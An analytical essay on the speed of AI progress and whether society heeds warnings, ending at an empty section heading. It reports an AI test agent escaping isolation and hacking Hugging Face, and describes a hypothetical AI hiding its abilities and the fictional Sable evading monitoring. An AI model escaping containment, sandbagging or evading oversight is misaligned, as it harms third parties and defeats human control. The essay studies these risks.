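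Some narrow systems did become extremely strong. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, needed three hours of play against itself to become better at chess than any human in history, according to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*. But today's general systems grew out of language models trained on enormous quantities of text, not out of AlphaZero or AlphaFold. The early language models were already broad enough to attempt a poem, a contract or a computer program, but they did most of this work badly. Later training made them strong at some tasks much sooner than at others.

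General systems can still use specialised tools, which preserves part of Drexler's picture. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* that language models are mediocre at chess, but one that can use tools could download a chess engine and beat anyone. General models are also spreading in fields that use specialised AI. Bogaart and colleagues report that biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as often as specialised AI tools such as AlphaFold.

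Mathematics is an example of AI suddenly becoming strong in one field. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It therefore made progress on roughly one in eleven.

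Seven weeks later, Kelly and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a set of 544 questions that people find easy. They built it from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent answers across repeated tries and close variants of each question, the average fell to 86 percent. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the errors.

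The transition is therefore very different for a mathematician than for someone who reads technical drawings for a living. Drexler's path would have brought AI to the professions one at a time, because companies would have built one service at a time. In practice, AI is also reaching professions unevenly, but nobody chooses the order in advance, and a single new model can bring advances in dozens of fields at once.

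### Small gains with abrupt effects

The drop from about 97 percent to 86 percent matters because most useful work has many steps. Suppose a task has 100 steps, any mistake ruins the result, and the chance of getting a step right is always p. The chance of finishing the task is then p¹⁰⁰.

| Reliability per step | Success on a 100-step task | Steps in a task that succeeds half the time |
|---|---|---|
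| 98% | 13% | 34 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 61% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |

Raising an assistant's success rate on each step from 99 to 99.9 percent is a small improvement in the laboratory, less than one percentage point, but it turns an assistant that usually fails at a long task into one that usually succeeds. An employer who needs nine successes in ten would have no use for the first assistant and might reorganise an office around the second.

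The last column gives one possible reason METR's horizons grow exponentially. If developers cut the error rate by the same proportion every few months, the length of task that a model can finish in 50% of attempts grows by a constant factor over each of those periods.

This calculation simplifies how AI systems fail on real tasks. METR found that on tasks taking people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If failure came only from random slips, tasks of similar length would all have similar success rates. Some failures evidently come from lacking an ability altogether, and extra care would not fix those. The calculation also leaves out AI systems' ability to notice and repair their own mistakes.

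When progress appears to happen also depends on how much reliability a user needs. Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above METR's trend at 50 percent success, but on the trend or just below it at 80 percent. Someone who can easily check and discard bad work benefits from a new model well before someone who can't.

### How quickly effects spread

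Narayanan and Kapoor think that even a sudden gain in capability would have gradual effects. They argue that general AI would lack two features of the atomic bomb, which was impossible to miss and changed world politics at once. In their view, no particular level of ability has special significance, so nobody could be sure when a company had built general AI, and a company's announcement would give businesses and governments no reason to act.

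They base this on how earlier technologies spread. Electricity, computing and the internet each took decades to change the economy, because firms had to develop products, retrain staff and reorganise work, and governments had to write new rules. According to figures that Narayanan and Kapoor use, quoted in Second Thoughts, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The delay is even longer where errors are dangerous. Waymo's driverless cars have been in development for about twenty years, because they had to learn through slow field trials on real roads.

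Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning what it can do to the world, which depends on the access people give it. They expect businesses and regulators to keep that access limited. If they are right, society will have decades to adapt even if laboratories improve capabilities very quickly.

AI might, however, remove some of these delays itself. Factories had to be rebuilt around electric motors, whereas a capable AI system might adapt to an existing job or do much of the reorganising. Second Thoughts adds that a few nimble firms or lightly regulated countries might adopt AI early and outcompete the rest. Some recent evidence supports this. Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily AI use had more than doubled, and that the price of a given level of AI performance was falling faster than prices had for any earlier transformative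 technology. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 million in computing today would cost under $1,000 in five years.

The stronger reply is that some effects don't need wide adoption. A cyberattack needs only a few capable users. Hospitals and schools aren't protected from one by being slow to adopt new technology, and their slowness may leave more old software in place to attack. AI research doesn't need wide adoption either, because an AI company can be the first and heaviest user of its own models. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this. They doubt that AI can accelerate AI research without limit, but they allow that it might, and that this could cause some sudden effects even while diffusion stayed slow. They also agree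 that the world needs early warning of it. Their account is persuasive about jobs and productivity, but much less so about dangers that a few organisations could create.

Genewein and colleagues also doubt that general AI would arrive as a single transforming step. But they think progress might keep accelerating, which would produce a series of large changes across science and technology. They don't assume the changes would be decades apart.

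### Fast change without a jump

In a 2023 model, Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, tried to calculate how long a takeoff without jumps would last. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which explains the model in detail, compares such a takeoff to Mount Everest, whose height changes without jumps but very steeply.

Davidson ranks AI systems by effective compute, meaning the computing power used to train them, adjusted upwards for better algorithms. Davidson models how long it would take to get from AI that could do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. Davidson's estimates of the increase in effective compute needed range from 10-fold to a billion-fold, and cluster around 10,000-fold.

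Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute is growing about tenfold a year. Each year, chips provide about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, companies spend 2.5 times as much, and algorithms become three times as efficient. These multiply to about 11, which the researchers round down to ten. At that rate, effective compute grows 10,000-fold in four years. Even if AI does not speed up AI research, it could therefore go within four years from being unable to do most of the world's work to being able to do it.

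Davidson adds two kinds of feedback. Impressive AI attracts investment, which pays for larger training runs, and AI does a growing share of the research on algorithms and chips. The model also allows for bottlenecks, since a million AI researchers may still have to wait for an experiment to finish. A simplified version of the standard economic formula shows how this works. If L is research labour and C is computing power for experiments, both starting at 1 and equally important, then

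research output = (½L^−0.5 + ½C^−0.5)^−2

Davidson chose the exponent of −0.5 inside the brackets based on the parts of the economy that seemed most similar. If AI multiplies research labour by 100 while computing power stays fixed, output rises by a factor of only 3.3. Unlimited labour would raise it by a factor of four. But at 3.3 times the speed, four years of research would still take less than fifteen months.

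In Davidson's central result, AI goes from being able to do 20 percent of jobs to being able to do all of them in about three years, and it far exceeds human ability within another year. These figures don't measure how much of that work firms would actually give to AI. By Christiano's definition, this pace could still count as a slow takeoff. The model's calendar dates are less useful. Davidson guessed that investors would recognize AI's importance around 2034, which already looked too late when Astral Codex Ten wrote about the model.

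The model's weakest point is its assumption that more effective compute always brings proportionately better AI. MIRI researchers think someone might find a new method that works far better than current ones, and they point to the short evolutionary distance between chimpanzees and people who build rockets. No economic model can rule that out. Reasoning models are the closest recent example, and they brought roughly a year's progress at once, which favours Davidson, though this is only one case.

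Whether the feedback sustains itself depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. In a 2023 talk at Anthropic, Davidson gave the example of one AI researcher that spends three months writing three papers, the results of which let the same chips run two copies of that researcher. If doubling the number of copies again takes four papers, the two copies finish in two months and progress speeds up, but if it takes eight, they need four months and progress slows down. Progress accelerates as long as each doubling takes less than twice the effort of the one before. The best evidence Davidson had, from image-recognition software, was noisy and very slightly favored acceleration.

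### How much AI research AI now does

AI companies began to publish figures on this in 2026. Anthropic estimated in a September post that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Sarma and colleagues suggest abandoning plans that assume general AI is far off once that share reaches 50 percent.

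OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports success rates for AI agents working alone on the company's research tasks. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

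OpenAI's figures imply a 50 percent horizon of perhaps two or three hours on real research work, while METR's test gave at least 16 hours for a model from April. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that forecasts based on METR's chart badly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap grew between June and October. Naam is right that practical ability is lower than the chart suggests, since METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, while real projects are messy. But a success rate that doubles in seven months is rising fairly quickly.

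Small contributions can add up or stall at the hard part. In a test described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR had six models try to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already optimised heavily. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1 and 1.5 percent. METR estimated that AI was cheaper than human researchers only for budgets up to a limit, which ranged from $0 to $3,300 depending on the model. Those models are now at least a generation old.

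METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on eleven weeks inside the company, provides the most direct evidence about the overall pace. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up. In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

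Another possible explanation is that Anthropic was late to train reasoning models on a large scale. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on the forum LessWrong, observes that progress in OpenAI's models had a one-time speedup of about twofold in 2024, when AI was too weak to have helped much, and that Anthropic's had the same in late 2025. METR's findings are compatible with this explanation. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR thought causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and that the acceleration fell to 1.4 times when METR included every developer's models.

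The speed-up at Anthropic is better established than its cause. Even if AI caused most of it, we cannot yet infer from a doubling how far the feedback will go. Davidson noted that some economists would expect bottlenecks to cap the gain at two or three times, however much AI labour a company had. METR foresaw no major bottleneck in the next twelve months, but its view changed several times during the investigation and it had little confidence in that conclusion.

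### Progress that outsiders cannot see

METR could measure the acceleration only because it saw models that the public had not. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. An earlier estimate without the newest internal models put the speed-up at 1.7 times, and including them raised it to 1.9. Mowshowitz (thezvi) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could reasonably conclude that Claude Mythos was a one-off jump and that the underlying pace had not changed, though the internal models make that conclusion much harder to defend.

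Outsiders still cannot check most of this. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show rivals how to go faster. The second reason should carry some weight with anyone who wants a slower transition, but withholding the details means the public has to take the best evidence about the pace on trust.

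Delays in disclosure can matter as much as secrecy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR published that judgement sixteen weeks later, on 5 November, by which time Anthropic had trained the models' successors.

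## Do people notice and act on early warnings?

Much of the case for a gradual path depends on people responding to what they see along the way. The main objection is that they will get used to it instead. Each small step looks much like the last and nothing terrible follows, so people come to accept a danger that would have alarmed them if it had arrived all at once. A slow transition could then produce many warning events (visible, non-catastrophic failures that reveal a larger danger) and still leave society unprepared.

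A 2020 post on the Effective Altruism Forum accepts much of this objection. The writer finds it more plausible that gradual adoption will make everyone dismiss concern about AI as alarmist, but thinks people might instead come to see AI, like nuclear power, as needing strict safety measures, perhaps after an accident comparable to Chernobyl. Physicists checked whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere because the danger would have come at a single, obvious moment. When capabilities grow slowly, researchers may take each small step without checking. The writer still considers slow takeoff safer on the whole, because engineers who move in small steps are more likely to catch a problem before it becomes a catastrophe, and outsiders have more time to impose controls on a project that looks unsafe.

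Growing calmer as models are released without a disaster is sometimes reasonable. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI is dangerous, and that if it is, each new model has a one in ten chance of causing a disaster. After ten models without a disaster, the observer should lower the estimate to 26 percent, and after twenty, to 11 percent. But if the danger would begin only above a level of ability that no system has reached, the observer would see ten releases without a disaster whether or not AI was dangerous, so the estimate should stay at 50 percent. People who grow calmer in that situation are making a mistake, and they cannot learn this from experience until a system crosses the threshold.

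### Why there may be no fire alarm

The best-known argument that people will not act in time is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued that no event would ever make it common knowledge that general AI is near. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does too. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door, because most alarms are false. People leave the building anyway, because when an alarm rings they know that nobody will think them foolish for leaving.

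Yudkowsky relies on a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. When students were alone, 75 percent of them responded. At that rate, if three students each decided independently, at least one would respond about 98 percent of the time. But five of the eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. When a student sat with two actors who pretended not to care, only 10 percent responded. Eight groups is a small sample, but Yudkowsky had read several replications and variations and thought the effect was clear.

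On this view, signs of general AI will always be ambiguous, like smoke without a fire alarm. When a computer does something that people thought would require general intelligence, they can conclude either that general AI is closer or that the task was easier than it looked. Yudkowsky thought the second was mostly right when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. Experts may not help much, because a breakthrough can look distant to them until shortly before it happens. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur Wright said that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

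Yudkowsky also describes a conference panel where most of the prominent AI researchers on stage agreed that general AI was very far off. He asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) includes Yudkowsky's conclusion that people who wait for certainty will, in the average case, "not act at all until after it's essentially over".

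Part of this forecast now looks wrong. Yudkowsky expected that people might feel free to say general AI was ten years away only when it was about to arrive. Some leaders of AI laboratories now say publicly that it is one to four years away. Unless they are right, people became willing to make such predictions much sooner than he expected.

A warning event may not settle the disagreement over AI risk. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments that guests made on Lex Fridman's podcast, including 209 conclusions about whether AI threatens human existence. When they paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones, 82 percent of the pairs contradicted each other. The two sides disagreed about what would happen next and about what causes what, but rarely about current facts. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer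 scientist Roman Yampolskiy agree on the current state of the technology but not on how fast it will improve or whether people could recover from a failure.

Both sides can accept a warning event as a fact about the present without changing their minds. LeCun argues that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough, so an AI attack that defenders contain might strengthen his case as much as Yampolskiy's. Koçak and colleagues are more hopeful that new evidence can help policymakers and others who are not committed to a side. Podcast guests are unusually committed, so the public may be easier to persuade.

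### How quickly the unusual becomes normal

Research on reactions to weather provides direct evidence that people get used to gradual change. For *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change* (2019), Moore, Obradovich and colleagues collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States, dated March 2014 to November 2016. They counted the posts about weather in each county each week, and compared local temperatures with the 1980s average for the same week. Some places and seasons had warmed or cooled much more than others, which let the researchers measure how repeated exposure changed people's reactions.

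People posted more about the weather when it was unusual for the place and season. But after more than five years in a row of the same unusual cold, a county's residents no longer remarked on it. They got used to unusual heat even faster, though that estimate is less precise. People seemed to judge what was normal by the weather of two to eight years earlier.

People had stopped commenting on the extreme temperatures but were still affected by them. Moore and colleagues also measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made those posts more negative, even after five to ten years of exposure.

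When people judge change against a baseline that moves with their recent experience, they notice slow change much less than fast change. If something changes at a steady rate, the gap between the present and their baseline is roughly the yearly change multiplied by the number of years they look back. If temperatures rise by 0.05°C a year and people compare them with four years ago, the gap is 0.2°C, which is easily hidden by ordinary variation between years. Moore and colleagues projected that even if greenhouse gas emissions stayed very high, Americans would find about a quarter of the years this century cooler than they expected.

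AI has changed too fast to go unnoticed in this way. On Epoch AI's index, four years of progress at the recent pace is more than the entire gain from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5.2. Nobody has shown that people judge AI as they judge the weather. If they do, the objection is stronger the more gradual the path is. It is much weaker against a takeoff that is slow only in Christiano's sense.

People notice sharp events but may not draw larger conclusions from them. In a survey of 1,605 people, *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* found that those who had lived through more record-breaking heat days rated the heat of 2022 as worse than in earlier years, but were not measurably more likely to believe in climate change.

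### Voters reward relief more than preparation

Even a public that recognises a danger may not reward politicians who prepare for it. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in nearly all of the 3,141 US counties. They controlled for lasting differences between counties and for national conditions in each election year. When the government raised disaster relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences and emergency planning, won the party no measurable votes.

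Spending on preparedness nevertheless saved much more than it cost. Healy and Malhotra estimated that spending 1 percent more, about $6.7 million, reduced later damage by 0.105 percent. Disasters caused an average of $47 billion of damage in the three years before each of the 1996, 2000 and 2004 elections, so this saved about $49 million, or more than $7 for each dollar spent. Counting the benefits in later years, each dollar saved about $15. These are averages, and the next dollar would have saved less if the government had already funded the best projects.

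Federal spending shifted toward what voters rewarded. The table shows spending per person in the three years before each election, in 2008 dollars. It leaves out grants to fire departments, most of which were for dealing with terrorism after 2001.

| Election | Relief | Preparedness |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $5.00 | $1.41 |
| 1992 | $7.20 | $1.00 |
| 1996 | $37.42 | $1.11 |
| 2000 | $34.50 | $1.59 |
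| 2004 | $68.18 | $0.53 |

Governments tend to act when public attention is focused on a problem, so a disaster can make new policy possible, though not necessarily policy that prepares for the next one. Counties with more damage received more federal relief, but no measurable increase in preparedness spending. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency told Healy and Malhotra that after the Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989 and Hurricane Andrew in 1992, critics concentrated on the government's failure to help victims. The government learned from these disasters to provide more relief. Living with danger doesn't seem to make people demand preparation either. Residents of fire-prone parts of Northern California and of hurricane coasts are no more willing to pay for it than people who face little risk.

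Healy and Malhotra found little support for short-sightedness as the explanation, since the results were similar when they counted only spending in the year before the election. The kind of spending mattered more. Voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, but not relief with collective benefits, such as clearing debris. Most preparation for general AI, including safety testing and stronger computer security, also has collective benefits, so a government might win more votes by compensating the victims of an AI-run fraud than by preventing it. Governments also face pressures other than elections, though, and companies and regulators can prepare without waiting for voters.

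### When people do respond

The researcher Stefan Schubert argues in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016) that forecasters tend to make the opposite mistake and underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster once they see it coming. Marx, for instance, did not expect ruling classes to act to prevent revolution. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it. People who want to prompt action also often state a warning as if it were a prediction, which turns out to be wrong if the warning succeeds.

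Schubert's examples include the year 2000 computer problem. Programmers spent years repairing software that stored only the last two digits of the year, and little went wrong on 1 January 2000. But countries that did much less also had few serious failures, which weakens the example as evidence. One reader asked how many other supposedly averted disasters had really been coming. Others pointed to the First World War, the *Titanic* and the 2008 financial crisis, when people had time or warnings and still failed to prevent the worst. Nobody in the discussion had a representative sample of warnings, so the examples cannot show whether people more often act on false warnings or fail to act on real ones.

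Ozone depletion is a better case for Schubert's side. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most spray cans containing them in 1978. In 1985, British scientists reported that a large share of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. In 1987, before scientists had fully established what caused the Antarctic losses, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production of the gases. They later agreed to phase them out.

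Thirteen years passed between the first warning and the treaty. That would be fast enough if the transition took decades, but not if it took about three years, as in Davidson's central forecast.

A warning can prompt people to act without hurting anyone. In *Warning shots*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the writer recalls eating pizza several times a week despite knowing it was unhealthy. When a routine blood test showed high levels of fat, the risk felt real, and the writer changed habits almost immediately.

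Schubert accepts that people sometimes sleepwalk into disaster, and says this is more likely when the disaster arrives too fast, people can't clearly see whether it is coming, more immediate concerns crowd it out, conflict or free-riding prevents cooperation, or the problem is technically harder than it first seemed. A gradual path clearly helps with speed and may help people see whether a disaster is coming. It does little about rivalry between countries, and a longer transition may give immediate concerns more chances to take over.

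### The attack on Hugging Face

The clearest test so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of some of its most advanced models in what it described as a highly isolated environment. According to Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026), an AI agent escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets, to pursue its testing goal. Hugging Face reported that an autonomous AI system had attacked it. The following week, on 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible, and Altman called the event "a significant security incident", according to Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026).

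OpenAI published a technical report five weeks later. By then it was calling the incident a warning shot to the world, according to Muncaster (2026) in *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World*. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reported that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier, and that the company concluded it was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

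Many early reactions to the Hugging Face breach fitted what people already believed. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said the incident proved the company's long-held view that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, called for mandatory safety testing and disclosure of incidents. Matt Suiche, an engineer at a security company, told Geo News that his company's agents already achieved similar results without the latest models. The White House said it was monitoring the incident (Revell, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

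Some positions then changed quickly. Within days, Delangue demanded that OpenAI release complete records of the agent's behaviour and provide $100 million of computing power for defenders (Shah, 2026, *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*). On 12 September, less than eight weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress at the frontier. The Indian Express reported support from Altman, from Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer SpaceX, and from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The account of the governments' responses comes from Alberto, who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*.

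| | Earlier position | Position by mid-September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei (Anthropic) | Did not sign a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause | Called for slower progress |
| Altman (OpenAI) | Did not sign the letter | Backed Amodei and promised to admit independent evaluators |
| Musk (SpaceX) | Signed the letter | Backed Amodei |
| US government | White House was monitoring the incident | President Trump rejected a slowdown |
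| Chinese government | – | The state-run *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold China back |

Amodei's change of position is the most informative. Amodei said that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026, Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned agents might take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A weaker system had failed and done limited damage, which made a larger danger believable to one person with great influence over the pace of AI, as supporters of a gradual path had hoped.

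Other factors besides the incident contributed. Amodei also cited signs since May that AI was helping to build its successors, and an Anthropic researcher had resigned publicly that week over the risk of human extinction. Alberto notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were well ahead of their competitors, so they had less to lose from a slowdown. Musk and Altman did not change sides, since Musk had supported a pause three years earlier and Altman had long favoured a gradual transition in principle.

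OpenAI also paused training of GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks, and its largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold in mid-September while the company added safeguards. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI disclosed similar incidents involving their own agents, according to The Indian Express.

Trump refused on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times* accused the United States of trying to keep its monopoly on advanced technology. These responses suggest that a warning can persuade the people who build AI well before it changes relations between rival states. They don't show that either government thought the attack unimportant, because both were responses to a proposed remedy.

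### What makes a warning effective

People can act on a warning only if they can see it. The attack on Hugging Face became public quickly because it hit an outside company, which announced it. The behaviour that led to the attack had been developing since May inside OpenAI, where outsiders could not observe it. If the agent had stayed inside OpenAI's systems, the public might have learned of this behaviour much later or not at all.

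A clear cause also matters, because it determines what people ask for. Once scientists had traced ozone loss to a particular group of gases, governments knew what to restrict. The cause of the Hugging Face attack is easier to dispute. OpenAI blamed both its models' alignment and its security, while outside analysts cited by Shah stressed the company's failure to isolate the test fully. People who blame the test environment will want better isolation, which leaves the pace of development unchanged, while those who blame the models have a reason to want slower progress.

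Warnings are also more effective when a remedy is available. Chemical companies could develop substitutes for chlorofluorocarbons, and programmers knew how to repair old software. After the Hugging Face attack, the first remedies were ones a single company could adopt, such as a short pause in training or a promise to admit outside evaluators. Slowing the whole field would require agreement between competing companies, and eventually between the United States and China, so the conflict and free-riding on Schubert's list are obstacles.

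Finally, somebody has to keep pressing for action after news coverage fades. Hurricane victims want relief, and voters reward politicians who provide it, but few people organise to demand flood defences. Hugging Face was an identifiable victim with a prominent chief executive, a large community of developers and specific demands. But most people who would benefit from preventing the next attack do not know that they would.

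A reader of Yudkowsky's essay noted that people obey fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood. To make up for ambiguous warnings, the reader suggested that society choose some advance in AI, even a slightly arbitrary one, and train people to respond when it arrives. AI laboratories have begun to write such triggers into their safety policies, but people can still disagree about whether a system has reached one, as METR's review of Anthropic's early warning threshold showed.

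## Do lessons from weaker systems hold for stronger ones?

So far, people have only studied AI that its developers can switch off, retrain or withdraw. Some critics of the gradual path argue that this experience will not carry over to AI that could overpower its developers. If they are right, extra years of practice would help very little, even if people heeded every warning.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, made this case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The "it" is superintelligence, which a LessWrong *Book review* describes as a mind far better than any person at almost every kind of predicting and steering events. They hold that if anyone builds one with anything like present methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die.

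The objection combines two claims. One is that humanity faces a single decisive test when the first AI able to take over the world arrives, even if that AI is only a small step beyond earlier systems. The other is that more capable systems fail in ways that weaker ones did not. Either claim could be true without the other, since the decisive test might resemble earlier ones, and new kinds of failure might keep appearing without any of them being fatal.

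### One decisive test

Yudkowsky and Soares write in their book that "humanity only gets one shot at the real test". Clara Collier argues in *More Was Possible* (2025), a review in Asterisk magazine, that this claim depends on a sudden jump in AI ability, an assumption the book barely defends. Collier thinks that if AI improves continuously, even quite fast, people will have more than one shot, because the systems they study will resemble the ones they have to control. Collier adds that Yudkowsky once expected AI to pass almost instantly from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein, but it has spent years in between.

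Max Harms, an alignment researcher, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the argument does not depend on a sudden jump in capability. Harms compared superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers detect too late for a second attempt at deflecting it. Engineers know much of what they need from flying other spacecraft, but they still get only one attempt because failure would kill everyone. Similarly, developers might learn a lot from a weaker AI that tries to take over and fails, but they would not gain experience with AI strong enough to succeed.

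Harms also thought that Collier had misread Yudkowsky, and that Yudkowsky considers current research insufficient rather than irrelevant. Harms favours a long, slow period of exposure to AI that is not yet extremely dangerous, provided it does not give people false confidence.

In the comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier withdrew the claim that the book's argument requires AI to improve itself explosively, but maintained that it requires some radical break between the first general AI and earlier systems. Collier also questioned whether every misaligned superintelligence could take over the world. That depends on how well people and other AI systems working with them can resist. There may be a wide range of ability in which AI outperforms human experts but cannot defeat everyone at once. For example, biologists had told Collier that the engineered organisms in takeover stories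 would take many slow experiments to develop, however intelligent the designer.

Harms is right that nobody can repeat a test that kills everyone, even if progress is smooth. But this is nearly true by definition, and it leaves open how likely people are to pass. Collier objected to the book's claim that doom is certain, but did not claim that people would pass, and would have agreed that the chance of everyone dying is unacceptably high.

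Engineers have passed tests of this kind by rehearsing most of the parts first. In May 1969, Apollo 10 astronauts flew a lander to within about 15 kilometres of the Moon's surface, and two months later Apollo 11 landed on the first attempt. The rehearsal was informative because a lander works the same way whether or not the flight is a test, which may not be true of AI systems.

### Why stronger systems might fail differently

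In a 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano argued that before people can build something impressive, they can usually build a slightly worse version of it. The Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that this would let people test how AI slightly below human level behaves before anyone built something more dangerous. Christiano still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

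Yudkowsky answered that some inventions, such as the atomic bomb, have no slightly worse version, and that progress that looks smooth on a graph can have abrupt effects. He also thought AI might hide its abilities. In the post's example, an AI that wants to destroy humanity has an IQ of 200, needs an IQ of 800 to build the necessary weapon, and doubles its IQ every six months. Its best plan is to wait a year while pretending to be less capable than it is. Tests would then be most misleading for systems just below the threshold, the ones Christiano's argument relies on.

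They also disagreed about the leap from chimpanzees to humans. Christiano replied that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could suddenly produce a large gain in those abilities. He said that features of a technology also often change rapidly when nobody is optimising them. He expected AI companies to find the easy improvements early because they train their systems to be useful.

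That last point supports Yudkowsky's side more than Christiano's. Companies do not try to train models to disobey or mislead them, so these are mostly features nobody is optimising for. Even if Christiano is right that ability grows smoothly, misbehaviour could still appear abruptly.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the danger with a fictional model, Sable, which its developers leave to think for sixteen hours overnight. Sable reasons in strings of numbers instead of English, and its concepts drift so far from human ones that the developers' monitoring stops working. They compare the monitoring to an alarm that responds to thoughts about gods throwing lightning bolts. The alarm might work in both English and Spanish, but it would fail once the thinker began to reason about electricity and air pressure.

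Collier took Sable, the AI in the book's story, as proof that the book's argument needs a sudden jump. Another commenter disagreed, saying Sable differs from its predecessors by about three technical advances, much as GPT-5 differed from GPT-4. Earlier models in the story, the commenter added, had similar thoughts but could not act on them. The commenter thought the book's real argument was that safeguards have had many unexpected failures, so developers should expect more. Collier found this more persuasive than the story but pointed out that supervision has also worked many times. This mixed record supports caution, but it can't show that failure is certain.

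### When do small steps reduce the risk?

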